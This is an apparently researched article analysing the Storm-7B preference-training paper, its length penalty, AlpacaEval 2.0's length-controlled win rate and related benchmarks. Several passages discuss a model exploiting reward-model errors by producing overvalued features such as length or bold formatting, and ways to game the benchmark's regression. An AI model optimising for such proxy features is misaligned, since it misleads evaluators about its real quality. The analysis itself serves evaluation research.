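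In round 2, the model writes two answers of its own to each prompt. It samples them at temperature 1, drawing each token with the probability it assigns to that token. A lower temperature would favor the most likely tokens and make the two answers more alike. Starling-RM-34B ranks the answers, and Liu and colleagues then train the model with the LR-DPO loss, which gives more weight to pairs in which the shorter answer ranked higher. Round 3 repeats these steps with the model from round 2 and produces Storm-7B.

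The labels in rounds 2 and 3 are probably less accurate than the 80.7% measured on Chatbot Arena. Chatbot Arena compares answers from different models, whereas in these rounds one model writes both answers, so the two are often close in quality. Devine suspects that near-equal answers make GPT-4's rankings unstable, and a reward model trained on those rankings would have the same difficulty with such answers.

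### Settings and missing details

Each round lasts one epoch, with a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-6}$ and batches of 48 pairs, on eight Nvidia A100 GPUs. Liu and colleagues did not update all 7 billion parameters. They used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes each weight matrix $W$ that it adapts and learns an addition to it, the product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + BA$$

The rank, 128 for Storm-7B, is the number of columns in $B$ and of rows in $A$. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, a size that occurs throughout Mistral-7B, has 16.8 million entries, while $B$ and $A$ together have about 1 million, so LoRA trains about 6% as many numbers. This saves memory but limits the kinds of change that one round can make.

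Liu and colleagues removed prompts that overlap with AlpacaEval so that Storm-7B would not train on the test questions. They filtered only their own training data. Zhu and colleagues had already trained the reward model on Nectar, so it may have learned GPT-4's rankings of answers to some of the test prompts.

The paper leaves out several details that another team would need, including the number of prompts in each round. One epoch would take about 3,800 training steps if a round used all of Nectar, but about 1,270 if Liu and colleagues split Nectar evenly among the rounds. The difference matters because the effect of the length penalty depends partly on how early training stops.

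They also searched over three values of $\beta$ (0.01, 0.03 and 0.1) but did not report which they chose. The choice matters because $\beta$ determines how long the length margin dominates the weights within a round. The paper gives no random seeds either, so even a team that guessed every other setting correctly could not repeat the same sequence of samples and batches.

The model card by Liu and colleagues provides the weights, a short program for generating answers and a script for running AlpacaEval, so anyone willing to pay for the judge model can check the score. The release doesn't include the training code or the preference pairs. After the release, lead author Jie Liu's Hugging Face profile listed no public datasets and no models other than Storm-7B. Nobody appears to have published a reproduction of the training run. Since the starting model, Nectar and the reward model are all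 public, another team could train a similar model, but a different result would be hard to interpret because it might come from a flaw in the original finding or from a wrong guess about $\beta$.

### What the rising reward means

The mean reward rose from −6.57 in the first dataset to −5.28 in the second and −4.31 in the third. The first dataset appears to consist of Nectar's answers, and the later two contain the model's own. If so, after one round of training, a 7-billion-parameter model scored higher on average than the two best of Nectar's seven answers, even though GPT-4 was among the models that wrote the seven.

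Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a lead of 1.29 corresponds to a 78% chance of winning a comparison, and the full gain of 2.26 corresponds to 91%. If the gap were the same on every prompt, the reward model would predict that GPT-4 prefers the twice-trained model's answers to Nectar's best about nine times in ten.

The three averages are comparable if the rounds used the same prompts or large random samples from Nectar, but they could mislead if the mix of topics changed, because the reward model's scores for different prompts need not be on a common scale. Its training loss depends only on differences between answers to the same prompt, so adding 5 to the score of every answer about cooking would leave the loss unchanged. The datasets also contain no answers from openchat-3.5-0106 before training. It may already have scored above −6.57, in which case less of the first gain came from round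 1. Round 3's pairs come from the model before its last round of training, so no dataset contains answers from the finished Storm-7B.

The rise may be due to better answers. The reward model matches human choices in about four of five comparisons on Chatbot Arena, so people should on average prefer answers that it scores much higher. Liu and colleagues also sampled several answers to each prompt from Storm-7B and kept the one that Starling-RM-34B scored highest, which raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 50.5% to 61.6%. If Storm-7B had learned only to exploit errors in the reward model, picking its highest-scoring answers should not have helped this much. But AlpacaEval 2.0 uses a GPT-4 model as the judge, so the gain shows only that the reward model still tracks GPT-4's preferences on Storm-7B's answers.

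The other explanation is that the model learned to produce features that the reward model overvalues. Length is an obvious candidate for the first gain, since round 1 had no length penalty. It is a less likely cause of the second, because the model that wrote round 3's answers had just been trained with a length penalty. Formatting could explain both gains. In another experiment, *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) found bold text in 26.9% of answers after iterative DPO, compared with 4.2% after offline DPO, and lists in 55.6%, compared with 44.8%. The length-controlled win rate, which corrects for length but not for bold text, was also higher after iterative DPO, at 33.1% compared with 21.4%. Scores on two mathematics tests and a coding test differed by about a point or less.

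An earlier result from Nectar's creators also suggests that much of the gain could be in style. They trained Starling-7B against a reward model based on GPT-4's rankings. The card for *Starling-LM-7B-alpha* shows that its score on the original AlpacaEval rose from 88.5% to 92.0%, but its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 64.3% to 63.9%. The Decoder quotes the creators' conclusion that this kind of training "primarily enhances the style of the responses". Better style can be a real improvement, since a clear, well-organized answer is more useful than a muddled one with the same facts.

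Both explanations are probably partly right. It seems unlikely that a 7-billion-parameter model's answers became so much better in substance than the best of Nectar's, but the gain under selection makes pure exploitation unlikely too. The reward scores can't show how much each explanation contributes, because training selects for higher scores and both predict a rise. Human raters could compare answers from the three datasets, or a reward model trained on other people's judgements could score them. Liu and colleagues used only GPT-4 as a proxy for human judgement, which they list as a limitation.

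## The AlpacaEval 2.0 result and how it is measured

Liu and colleagues' main evidence for Storm-7B is its length-controlled (LC) win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, which rose from 17.7% for the starting model to 50.5% after three rounds. A GPT-4 model judges the answers, and a statistical correction adjusts the score for their length.

### How the benchmark works

The 805 prompts in AlpacaEval 2.0 come from five public collections, including Anthropic's dialogue data. AlpacaEval's developers acknowledge on its website that the prompts are mainly simple instructions. Each prompt calls for a single reply. GPT-4 Preview's baseline answers are stored, so every model is compared with the same ones.

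PyPI's *AlpacaEval* page describes the procedure. The model under test answers all the prompts. For each one, the judge, also GPT-4 Preview, sees the prompt and both answers in random order and outputs a single token that names the better answer. The software records the probability that the judge gave to each of the two possible tokens rather than a plain win or loss, so a narrow preference might count as 0.6 and a clear one as 0.99. The average over the 805 prompts is the raw win rate. A run takes about three minutes and costs less than $10, so developers can repeat it often while they build a model.

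To validate such judges, the developers collected four human judgements on each of about 650 pairs of answers. A GPT-4 Turbo judge similar to the current one agreed with the human majority 68.1% of the time. A single person agreed with the majority of the others 65.7% of the time, so by this test the judge is about as good as one crowd worker. But a rule that always picks the longer answer agreed with the majority 62.2% of the time. Most of the judge's agreement could therefore come from length, and a developer could raise a model's win rate by making its answers longer.

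### The length-controlled win rate

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, introduced a correction that became the benchmark's default score in March 2024. They fit a logistic regression to the judge's preferences. With the baseline's own constants absorbed into the model's, the predicted probability that the model wins on prompt $x$ is

$$q = \sigma\big(\mu + \phi\,\tanh(d/s) + \psi\,\gamma_x\big)$$

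The model term $\mu$ is the model's general advantage or disadvantage against the baseline. In the length term, $d$ is the length of the model's answer minus the length of the baseline's, $s$ is the standard deviation of this difference across prompts, and $\phi$ measures how strongly length is linked to winning. The function $\tanh$ flattens for large values, so the first extra paragraph matters more than the tenth. In the instruction term, $\gamma_x$ describes how hard the prompt is for the baseline, and $\psi$ measures how much the model's results depend on that difficulty.

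Setting the length difference to zero removes the length term, and the LC win rate is the average of the remaining predictions over all prompts:

$$\text{LC win rate} = 100 \times \frac{1}{805}\sum_x \sigma(\mu + \psi\,\gamma_x)$$

Suppose a model has $\mu = -0.3$, $\phi = 0.8$ and $\psi = 1$, and $s$ is 1,000 characters. These numbers and the three prompts below are invented.

| Prompt | Length difference | Length term | Instruction term | Predicted win, actual lengths | Predicted win, equal lengths |
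|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1,000 | 0.61 | 0.5 | 69% | 55% |
| B | +2,000 | 0.77 | −0.5 | 49% | 31% |
| C | −500 | −0.37 | 0 | 34% | 43% |
| Average | | | | 51% | 43% |

The model seems slightly better than the baseline only before the length correction, which removes the benefit of its longer answers to A and B. The correction also raises its chance of winning on C, where its answer was shorter. Doubling the extra length from 1,000 to 2,000 characters adds only 0.16 to the length term.

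Dubois and colleagues estimated the difficulty of each prompt once, using all the models on the leaderboard, and kept those values fixed. They fit the other three coefficients separately for each model, so adding a new model doesn't change the scores of the old ones. As with a raw win rate, the baseline scores exactly 50% against itself, and if one model scores 60% against a second, the second scores 40% against the first.

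A developer could game a regression like this by cutting all of a model's answers to a few characters, except for those that are much better than the baseline's and about as long. The short answers would lose, the regression would attribute the losses to length, and the predicted win rate at equal length would be high. When Dubois and colleagues did this to answers from GPT-4, the raw win rate was 3.7% and the LC win rate was 25.9%. They added a mild penalty on large values of $\phi$, so that the regression attributes poor results to the model first and to length second. This lowered the gamed LC win rate to 12.2% and made almost no difference to the scores of ordinary models.

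The regression also can't separate the effect of length from the effect of qualities that accompany it. If a model's longer answers win because they contain more useful information, $\phi$ captures that advantage too, and the correction removes it.

### How well the correction works

Dubois and colleagues compared the benchmark's ranking of 38 models with that of Chatbot Arena, where people judge the responses. The rank correlation was 0.94 for the raw win rate and 0.98 for the LC win rate, an improvement that is suggestive but not conclusive (p = 0.07). LMSYS's *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) gives a lower correlation, 0.91, for 20 top models. LMSYS, the group behind Chatbot Arena, was introducing a rival benchmark at the time, but the correlation would also tend to be lower among models of similar strength, because they are harder to rank correctly.

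Dubois and colleagues also asked models to be either as concise or as detailed as possible. A score that measures quality at equal length should change little between the two instructions.

| Model | Win rate | Concise | Standard | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Preview | Raw | 22.9% | 50.0% | 64.3% |
| GPT-4 Preview | LC | 41.9% | 50.0% | 51.6% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | Raw | 9.4% | 15.8% | 23.2% |
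| GPT-4 (June 2023) | LC | 21.6% | 30.2% | 33.8% |
| Claude 2.1 | Raw | 9.2% | 15.7% | 24.4% |
| Claude 2.1 | LC | 18.2% | 25.3% | 30.3% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Raw | 13.7% | 18.3% | 24.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | LC | 23.0% | 23.7% | 23.2% |

For GPT-4 Preview, the correction narrows the range from 41 points to 10. For Mixtral, an open model from Mistral AI, it nearly eliminates the effect. But Claude 2.1 still gains 12 points when asked for detail instead of concision, compared with 15 before the correction. The gain shrinks more in relative terms, because the model's LC scores are higher than its uncorrected ones. Across models, the standard deviation of the scores relative to their size falls from 25% to 10%.

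*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), from researchers at Meta and New York University, reports a similar remaining effect in a version of Meta's 8-billion-parameter model Llama-3-8B-Instruct that was trained to obey word limits. When the researchers varied the limits, the same model's LC win rate ranged from 23% to 29%.

Neither experiment proves that the judge's bias causes the remaining effect, because a model that has to be brief may leave out useful information. Whatever the cause, a developer can shift the LC win rate several points by adjusting answer length.

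Another way to control for length is to compare answers of similar length. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) does this with baseline answers in five length ranges. It also finds that the LC win rate greatly reduces the advantage of long answers, which is separate evidence in favor of the regression.

### Storm-7B's scores by round

Liu and colleagues tested their model on the benchmark after each round of training. The table also includes three OpenAI models and the best open model on the official leaderboard at the time.

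| Model | LC win rate | Raw win rate | Average length, characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| openchat-3.5-0106 (starting model) | 17.7% | 12.4% | 1,376 |
| After round 1 | 29.4% | 30.5% | 2,058 |
| After round 2 | 42.1% | 41.7% | 1,938 |
| After round 3 (Storm-7B) | 50.5% | 50.3% | 2,045 |
| GPT-4 Preview (November 2023) | 50.0% | 50.0% | 2,049 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 55.0% | 46.1% | 1,802 |
| GPT-4 Omni (May 2024) | 57.5% | 51.3% | 1,873 |
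| Llama3-70B-Instruct | 34.4% | 33.2% | 1,919 |

The lengths must be in characters, although neither Liu and colleagues' table nor the benchmark's documentation gives a unit. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* puts GPT-4 Preview's average answer at 324 words. Dividing GPT-4 Preview's length of 2,049 by 324 gives 6.3 units per word, which is about right for characters in English, including spaces and punctuation, but far too many for tokens, since an English word is usually one or two tokens. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) also reports lengths on this benchmark in characters.

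The table measures length in characters, but the training penalty is applied per token. If a token averages 4.5 characters, a difference of 100 characters in the table is about 22 tokens. At 0.02 per token, the penalty for that difference is about 0.4 units of reward. Misreading the table's figures as tokens would give 2 units.

Storm-7B's average answer is only 4 characters shorter than GPT-4 Preview's, so its LC and raw win rates differ by only 0.2 points. The tie with GPT-4 Preview would stand even if the regression were badly wrong. Storm-7B's standing against the newer OpenAI models, however, depends heavily on the length correction. By raw win rate, it beats GPT-4 Turbo by 4 points and is only 1 point behind GPT-4 Omni. After the correction, which raises those models' win rates because their answers are shorter, it trails GPT-4 Turbo by 4.5 points and GPT-4 Omni by 7.

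The match in length was partly deliberate. Liu and colleagues left the penalty out of round 1 because most top models on the leaderboard had average lengths of around 2,000, and they added it afterwards to keep answers near that level. That length is typical of this benchmark but isn't necessarily what users would want.

A similar length also makes the LC estimate more reliable. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* points out that the regression needs both long and short answers from a model to estimate how length affects its results. If nearly all of a model's answers are longer than the baseline's, the prediction for equal lengths is an extrapolation, and the software doesn't check for this. In one of the paper's experiments, training lengthened answers by an average of 1,883 characters, and the researchers suspect this made the LC win rate inaccurate. Storm-7B's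 answers are probably longer than the baseline's on some prompts and shorter on others, so this problem is unlikely to affect it much.

### Where the longer answers came from

Answers grew by 50% in round 1, from 1,376 to 2,058 characters, or from roughly 220 words to 325. They became 6% shorter in round 2 and grew by about as much in round 3, so Storm-7B's answers are slightly shorter than the round 1 model's but 49% longer than the starting model's.

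Whether Liu and colleagues' phrase "without increasing verbosity" is accurate therefore depends on the baseline. Measured by length, it is true relative to round 1 and GPT-4 Preview but false relative to openchat-3.5-0106, because Storm-7B's responses are about 50% longer than that model's.

In round 1 the raw win rate rose by 18.1 points and the LC win rate by 11.7. By the regression's estimate, about a third of the raw gain came from length and the rest from better answers, which suggests that some of the additional text was useful. The later rounds added 19.8 points to the raw win rate and 21.1 to the LC win rate while length barely changed, so those gains can't be due to longer answers, although they could still come from formatting.

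### What a lead of half a point means

The benchmark has only 805 prompts, so a different set of similar prompts would give a somewhat different score. Each judgement is a number between 0 and 1, and the standard deviation of such numbers is largest, at 0.5, when half are 0 and half are 1. The standard error of the raw win rate is therefore at most

$$100 \times \frac{0.5}{\sqrt{805}} \approx 1.8 \text{ points}$$

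The real error is a little smaller because many of the judge's preferences are less extreme. For a model with similar scores, *RainbowPO* (Zhao, Winata and colleagues, 2024) reports a standard error of 1.49 points on a raw win rate of 47.9% and 0.78 points on an LC win rate of 51.7%. The LC error is probably lower because the regression's smoothed predictions vary less from prompt to prompt than the judgements do. It may also omit uncertainty about the regression's coefficients.

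With a standard error of 0.78, the 95% interval for Storm-7B's LC win rate runs from about 49% to 52%. If the standard error is at its upper limit of 1.8, the interval runs from 47% to 54%. GPT-4 Preview's 50% has no error because it is true by definition. Storm-7B's lead of 0.5 points is well within the margin of error in both cases, so the data don't support Liu and colleagues' statement that it is the first open model to "surpass" GPT-4 Preview. The data do fit their more cautious wording, that it is on par. Storm-7B's 16-point lead over Llama3-70B-Instruct, a model ten times the size, is far too large to be due to chance.

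These intervals don't cover differences between training runs. A second run with the same settings might score a point or two higher or lower, and Liu and colleagues report only one run. If they picked any settings by their AlpacaEval score, the result would be slightly too high, because the best of several noisy scores is partly due to luck.

A score of 50% probably means that GPT-4 Preview, as a judge, rates Storm-7B's answers to mostly simple instructions about as highly as its own. It is hard to believe that the score reflects overall ability, because by the same measure Storm-7B is 20 points ahead of the June 2023 version of GPT-4, and a single round of offline training brought a 7-billion-parameter model to within a point of that version. The two models' answers may also differ in quality on individual prompts, since Storm-7B could win clearly on recipes, lose clearly on programming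 questions, and still average 50%.

### Beam search and best-of-n

Storm-7B normally generates an answer by sampling one token at a time. Liu and colleagues also tried methods that use more computation on each answer without training the model further.

| Method | LC win rate | Raw win rate | Average length, characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular sampling | 50.5% | 50.3% | 2,045 |
| Beam search, width 4 | 55.1% | 54.6% | 1,914 |
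| Best of 8 | 58.7% | 59.6% | 2,259 |
| Best of 64 | 61.6% | 63.0% | 2,340 |

Beam search extends the four most probable partial answers at each step and returns the most probable complete one. It needs no reward model, so the gain of 4.6 points comes from Storm-7B alone. The sample program in Liu and colleagues' model card uses a temperature of 1, which sometimes selects unlikely tokens, and avoiding those tokens may explain the improvement. The answers are also 6% shorter. Each added token lowers an answer's probability, so beam search tends to favor short answers unless it adjusts for length.

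Best-of-n gains more. It generates n answers and keeps the one that Starling-RM-34B, the reward model used in training, scores highest. Going from 1 answer to 8 adds 8.2 points, and going from 8 to 64 adds only 2.9.

The selected answers are also longer, by 10% with 8 samples and 14% with 64, and the raw win rate rises above the LC win rate. Since all the samples come from the same model, the reward model must be choosing longer answers than average. The longer answers may be better because they are more complete, or the reward model may still overvalue length.

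Liu and colleagues note that Storm-7B with best-of-64 sampling outperforms GPT-4 Omni, at 61.6% compared with 57.5%. The comparison is uneven because GPT-4 Omni gives one answer to each prompt, whereas Storm-7B generates 64 and a reward model almost five times its size selects one.

### Later scores and the benchmark today

Other small models soon matched Storm-7B. Zhao and colleagues raised Llama3-8B-Instruct from 22.9% to 51.7%, with answers averaging 1,878 characters. They used a single dataset of the starting model's own answers, ranked by a reward model, with no further rounds of sampling. Their loss divides each answer's change in log-probability by its length instead of subtracting a fixed penalty per token. A model of this size can therefore reach 50% without iterative training or a token penalty.

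By the end of 2024, the scores were much higher. Klu's *What is AlpacaEval?* lists an LC win rate of 76.7% for a 9-billion-parameter model based on Google's Gemma 2, and 78.5% for a system built on that model. LLM Stats' *AlpacaEval 2.0* lists 62.7% for IBM's Granite 3.3 8B. The highest entry in the official results, at 86.5%, is NullModel, an adversarial entry designed to show that the benchmark can be gamed. A high LC win rate alone is therefore weak evidence of quality, though nothing suggests that Storm-7B's score came from gaming the benchmark.

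The official leaderboard hasn't changed since December 27, 2024, and Klu describes it as stale as of October 2026. The software still receives small updates, and in August 2025 it gained an option to use GPT-4.1 as the judge. However, scores from different judges aren't comparable. For example, Zhao and colleagues' best model scored 51.7% with the standard judge and 63.9% with Llama-3-70B-Instruct.

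Researchers still use the benchmark to compare training methods on small models. *SP^2DPO* (2026), a paper on a variant of DPO, reports both raw and LC win rates. Wizwand's *Preference Alignment on AlpacaEval weighted gpt4 turbo 2.0* lists results from January 2026 for another method, GANPO. Llama3-8B-Instruct trained with GANPO reached an LC win rate of 50.5%, the same as Storm-7B's, and its answers averaged 1,834 characters. The same model scored 48.3% when trained with SimPO, the older method that GANPO builds on. Wizwand's *Chat on AlpacaEval Length Controlled (test)* includes results as recent as May 2026 for 8-billion-parameter models.

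## Training with and without the penalty

Liu and colleagues also ran all three rounds without the length penalty, which is plain iterative DPO. The resulting model has a higher raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 than Storm-7B, but its LC win rate is lower and its answers are almost three times as long.

| Training | Raw win rate | LC win rate | Average length, characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO (round 1 only) | 30.5% | 29.4% | 2,058 |
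| Iterative DPO, three rounds | 57.6% | 45.5% | about 5,600 |
| iLR-DPO, three rounds (Storm-7B) | 50.3% | 50.5% | 2,045 |

Neither method applies a penalty in round 1, so they differ only in rounds 2 and 3. Over those rounds, the unpenalized model's answers became 2.7 times as long, or about 65% longer each round if the growth was even, while Storm-7B's stayed about the same length. The penalty in round 2 also affected round 3's data, because the answers came from a different model than in the unpenalized run. The comparison therefore measures the combined effect of both penalized rounds.

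The paper's text gives the unpenalized model's LC win rate as 12%, but the table gives 45.5%. The 12 is presumably the gap between the raw and LC win rates, in percentage points. An LC win rate of 12% would put the model below openchat-3.5-0106, which scored 17.7% before any of this training. It would also mean that the penalty had quadrupled the LC win rate, when the actual increase was about a tenth.

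### Why the two win rates disagree

The penalty lowers the raw win rate by 7.3 points. Some of the lost text may have been useful, but the judge also scores answers higher simply for being longer. GPT-4 Preview itself reached 64.3% when Dubois and colleagues asked it for more detail. The unpenalized model's 57.6%, which is also higher than GPT-4 Omni's raw win rate, is therefore weak evidence that it is better than GPT-4 Preview.

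The LC win rate is 5 points higher with the penalty, so the regression estimates that Storm-7B's answers would do slightly better at equal length. A plausible explanation is that LR-DPO learns most from pairs in which the shorter answer won. In those pairs, something other than length must have determined the reward model's choice.

The estimate for the unpenalized model is uncertain, however. Its average answer is about 3,550 characters longer than the baseline's, nearly twice the increase that led *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* to question one of its own LC win rates. If nearly all the answers are that long, the regression cannot easily separate the effect of length from the model's general advantage. It attributes what it can to the model first, so it may count some of the judge's preference for long answers as quality. In that case, 45.5% is too high, and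 the true benefit of the penalty is more than 5 points.

The average alone doesn't show whether this happened. If half of the answers were 9,000 characters long and the rest were about 2,200, the average would also be 5,600. The regression would then include plenty of answers of ordinary length, and its estimate would be more reliable.

Dubois and colleagues list as a limitation their assumption that people want to compare models as if their answers were equally long. A user of the unpenalized model would get about 890 words per answer, compared with 325 from Storm-7B. The LC win rate removes the advantage that the judge gives to long answers, but it doesn't penalize them for taking longer to read.

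### Two sample answers

Liu and colleagues show both models' answers to two prompts, one about why the moon is visible by day and one about teaching a cat French. The unpenalized model keeps listing and summarizing much the same points until the text breaks off, while Storm-7B gives one list and stops. In these two cases, the penalty removed verbosity in the strict sense of words that add nothing.

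Failing to stop is a somewhat different fault from padding. A language model ends an answer by producing a special end token, and training that repeatedly favors longer answers can make that token less likely wherever the answer could reasonably end. If many answers reached the limit on generated tokens, the average of 5,600 characters partly reflects that limit and would have been even higher with a larger one.

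Storm-7B's shorter answer about the moon still contains factual errors. For example, it is wrong about which alignment of the sun, Earth and moon makes the moon easiest to see by day. A straight line is the worst alignment. At new moon, the moon is close to the sun in the sky and its lit side faces away from Earth. At full moon, it rises around sunset and sets around sunrise. The moon is much easier to see by day around half moon, when it is about 90 degrees from the sun and spends several daylight hours above the horizon.

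The length penalty can't correct such a mistake, because it penalizes a false sentence as much as a true one with the same number of tokens. Only the reward model's rankings can push the model toward accuracy. An error may even do more harm in a short answer if that answer looks more careful than a rambling one.

Liu and colleagues chose both examples, so the examples illustrate the fault but don't show how common it is. The average length suggests it is common. Counting repeated sentences in all 805 answers from each model would have measured this directly with little effort.

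### More epochs on the first dataset

Rounds 2 and 3 give the model both more training and new data, and the improvement in those rounds seems to depend on the new data. When Liu and colleagues trained for more epochs on the first dataset, which pairs Nectar's two top-ranked answers, they found no significant gain.

The result makes sense because, with hard labels, a second pass over the same data mostly widens the margins on pairs the model already ranks correctly. It also encourages the model to memorize the noise in GPT-4's rankings.

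But the test doesn't show which feature of the new data matters, because the later rounds of iLR-DPO change the source of the answers, the ranker and the loss together. Having Starling-RM-34B rank Nectar's original answers would have separated the effect of the ranker from that of fresh answers. The test also doesn't show whether several rounds are necessary, because it compared them with extra epochs on old answers rather than with one large round of the model's own answers. Zhao and colleagues later reached 51.7% with one such dataset, though they started from a different model.

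### How much one pair of runs can show

Liu and colleagues trained one model with each method and report no error bars. The difference in length is far too large to be due to chance, but the 5-point difference in LC win rate is less certain. *AdaDPO* (2026), a paper on a variant of DPO, reports a standard deviation of 1.8 points for a DPO model with a raw win rate of 44.5%. If both LC win rates had independent errors of that size, their difference would have a standard error of 2.5 points, so the gap would be two standard errors. The real error from judging is probably smaller, because LC estimates vary less than raw win rates and both models answer the same prompts.

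Results would also vary between training runs. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* reports three random seeds for a form of iterative DPO in which the model's implicit reward ranks the answers. The LC win rates were 14.2%, 12.6% and 12.6%. On the log-odds scale that the LC regression uses, this 1.7-point spread is equivalent to about 3.6 points near 50%. Those runs used only 5,000 prompts per round, so Storm-7B may vary less. Even so, a second pair of runs, with and without the penalty, could plausibly show a benefit of 2 points or of 8.

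The choice of settings adds another uncertainty. *AdaDPO* compares its method with DPO at 16 combinations of learning rate and $\beta$. Its method had a higher LC win rate in 13 of them but a higher raw win rate in only 9, so a team that tried only one combination could easily have picked the wrong method. Liu and colleagues searched over $\beta$ but report only one value of $\alpha$, 0.02.

Park and colleagues had tested their penalty more thoroughly. They used $\alpha$ values of 0.005 and 0.01 on dialogue and 0.2 and 0.5 on summaries, each with three values of $\beta$, and reported 90% confidence intervals. The $\alpha$ values for summaries were up to 100 times as large as those for dialogue, so there is little reason to expect 0.02 to suit another dataset or reward model.

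Park and colleagues also compared penalized models with models trained at a high $\beta$ of 0.5. Raising $\beta$ ties the model more closely to its reference and shortens its answers without any length term. When the answers were equally short, the penalized models' win rates were close to 20% better on dialogue and 15% better on summaries. This is good evidence that the penalty does more than keep the model close to its reference, at least in offline training. Liu and colleagues did not make this comparison, so nobody knows how Storm-7B would have compared with an unpenalized run at a higher $\beta$.

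### Other starting models and reward models

The closest outside test of the method gave a much weaker result. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* reports four rounds of iterative DPO on another fine-tuned version of Mistral-7B, with a different reward model, PairRM. Without a penalty, answers grew from 1,409 to only 1,709 characters, so there was little excess length to remove. Adding the R-DPO penalty left the LC win rate at 13.1%.

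In the search for a penalty strength, answers after one round averaged 1,385 characters with a weight of 0.01 and 1,519 with a weight of 0.1. The stronger penalty gave longer answers, though under this loss it should give shorter ones. Either the runs were noisy or the implementation had an error, and both possibilities make this test less informative.

The rapid growth in response length in Liu and colleagues' unpenalized run therefore isn't typical of all iterative DPO. Their reward model, Starling-RM-34B, may be partly responsible. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) used the same reward model to pick training pairs for a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. After one round, the model's LC win rate had slipped from 25.5% to 24.6%, whereas pairs picked by the model's own judgements raised it to 27.9%. The researchers suggest that Starling-RM-34B's length bias may explain its weaker result.

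A different reward model might thus have needed a smaller penalty, or none. *RLHF Workflow* (2024) gives some support for this. After three rounds of iterative DPO with the researchers' own reward model, a Llama-3-8B model gave answers averaging 656 tokens and had an LC win rate of 31.3%. With UltraRM-13B, which had a stronger length bias, answers averaged 745 tokens and the win rate was 20.7%.

### Simpler remedies

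Liu and colleagues compared their penalty only with no penalty. Other groups tried simpler ways to limit length at about the same time. *RLHF Workflow*, from May 2024, describes sampling 16 answers per prompt and deducting 0.001 per character from the reward before picking the best and the worst. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, from July, describes choosing the shortest of the answers scored near the top and rejecting the longest of those scored near the bottom.

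| Experiment | Remedy | LC win rate without | LC win rate with | Change in length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Length term in the loss | 45.5% | 50.5% | −63% |
| *RLHF Workflow* | Deduction from the reward | 31.3% | 38.1% | −42% |
| *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* | Short winners, last round only | 34.7% | 35.8% | −12% |
| *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* | Deduction from the reward | 13.1% | 12.2% | −1% |
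| *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* | Length term in the loss | 13.1% | 13.1% | −6% |

The deduction in *RLHF Workflow* raised the LC win rate by 6.8 points, more than the length term did for Liu and colleagues, so changing the loss isn't the only way to get a gain of this size. But the experiments differ in too many ways to rank the remedies, and *RLHF Workflow* measured length on another benchmark's prompts.

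The same kind of deduction had almost no effect on the other Mistral model, perhaps because the researchers sampled only two answers per prompt, so the deduction rarely changed which one ranked higher. With 16 answers, a short one often scores close to the best.

Choosing shorter answers as winners is no more dependable. In the Meta-Rewarding experiment, it lowered the raw win rate from 36.1% to 32.0% while the LC win rate rose slightly, the same pattern as in Liu and colleagues' comparison. In *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026), a report on a Russian-language model for company use, DPO lengthened an 8-billion-parameter model's average answer from 1,388 to 2,064 tokens. Rebalancing the training pairs toward shorter winners reduced the average only to 2,010.

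Stopping early would have been the easiest remedy. If length grew evenly across rounds, the unpenalized model's answers averaged about 3,400 characters after round 2. Stopping there would have avoided some of the excess length but also given up any improvement from round 3.

The comparison shows that, with this starting model and reward model, a penalty of 0.02 kept answers from nearly tripling in length, with no sign of a lower LC win rate. It can't show that LR-DPO is better than deducting for length from the reward or using a higher $\beta$. The penalty also isn't the main source of Storm-7B's score. Between round 1 and round 3, the LC win rate rose by 16.1 points without the penalty and 21.1 points with it, so by this estimate iterative training itself produced about three quarters of the 21.1-point gain.

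## Other chat tests and the preferences of their judges

Liu and colleagues also tested their models on two other chat benchmarks, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench. Storm-7B beat the unpenalized model on both. But on Arena-Hard it scored no higher than the model from the first round of training, and far below every GPT-4 model on the leaderboard.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0, LC win rate | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
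|---|---|---|---|
| openchat-3.5-0106 (starting model) | 17.7% | 13.0% | 6.59 |
| DPO, one round | 29.6% | 22.1% | 6.50 |
| Iterative DPO, no penalty | 45.5% | 18.1% | 6.41 |
| iLR-DPO (Storm-7B) | 50.5% | 20.7% | 7.02 |

The one-round DPO model is effectively Storm-7B after round 1. Their LC win rates differ by only 0.2 points, which could be due to random variation in the sampled answers.

### Arena-Hard

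Arena-Hard has 500 difficult prompts that real people typed into Chatbot Arena. In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) started with 200,000 prompts, removed duplicates, long conversations and non-English prompts, and sorted the rest into about 4,000 topics. GPT-4 Turbo then gave each prompt one point for each of seven qualities it had, such as specificity, required domain knowledge and the need for problem-solving. A greeting gets 0, and a request for a program that counts the faces in every frame of a video gets 7. Li and colleagues kept prompts with at least 6 points and drew two from each of 250 topics. In a separate count, only 18% of ordinary Chatbot Arena prompts scored that high.

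The standard judge is GPT-4 Preview, as on AlpacaEval 2.0, but here it writes its own answer to the prompt first. It then compares the model's answer with one from the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and picks one of five verdicts, from much better to much worse. It judges each pair twice, swapping the order of the answers, so each model gets 1,000 verdicts. A Bradley-Terry fit turns these into a win rate, which a heavy loss lowers more than a narrow one. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the judge picks the better answer in a single token, without writing any reasoning first.

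Liu and colleagues give no error bars, but LMSYS published 95% intervals for other models. For scores near 20%, these extend about 2 points either way, so two such models must be almost 3 points apart for the difference to be clear. Randomness in the judge adds little uncertainty. When it scored GPT-3.5 Turbo three times, the results were 23.05%, 22.93% and 22.75%.

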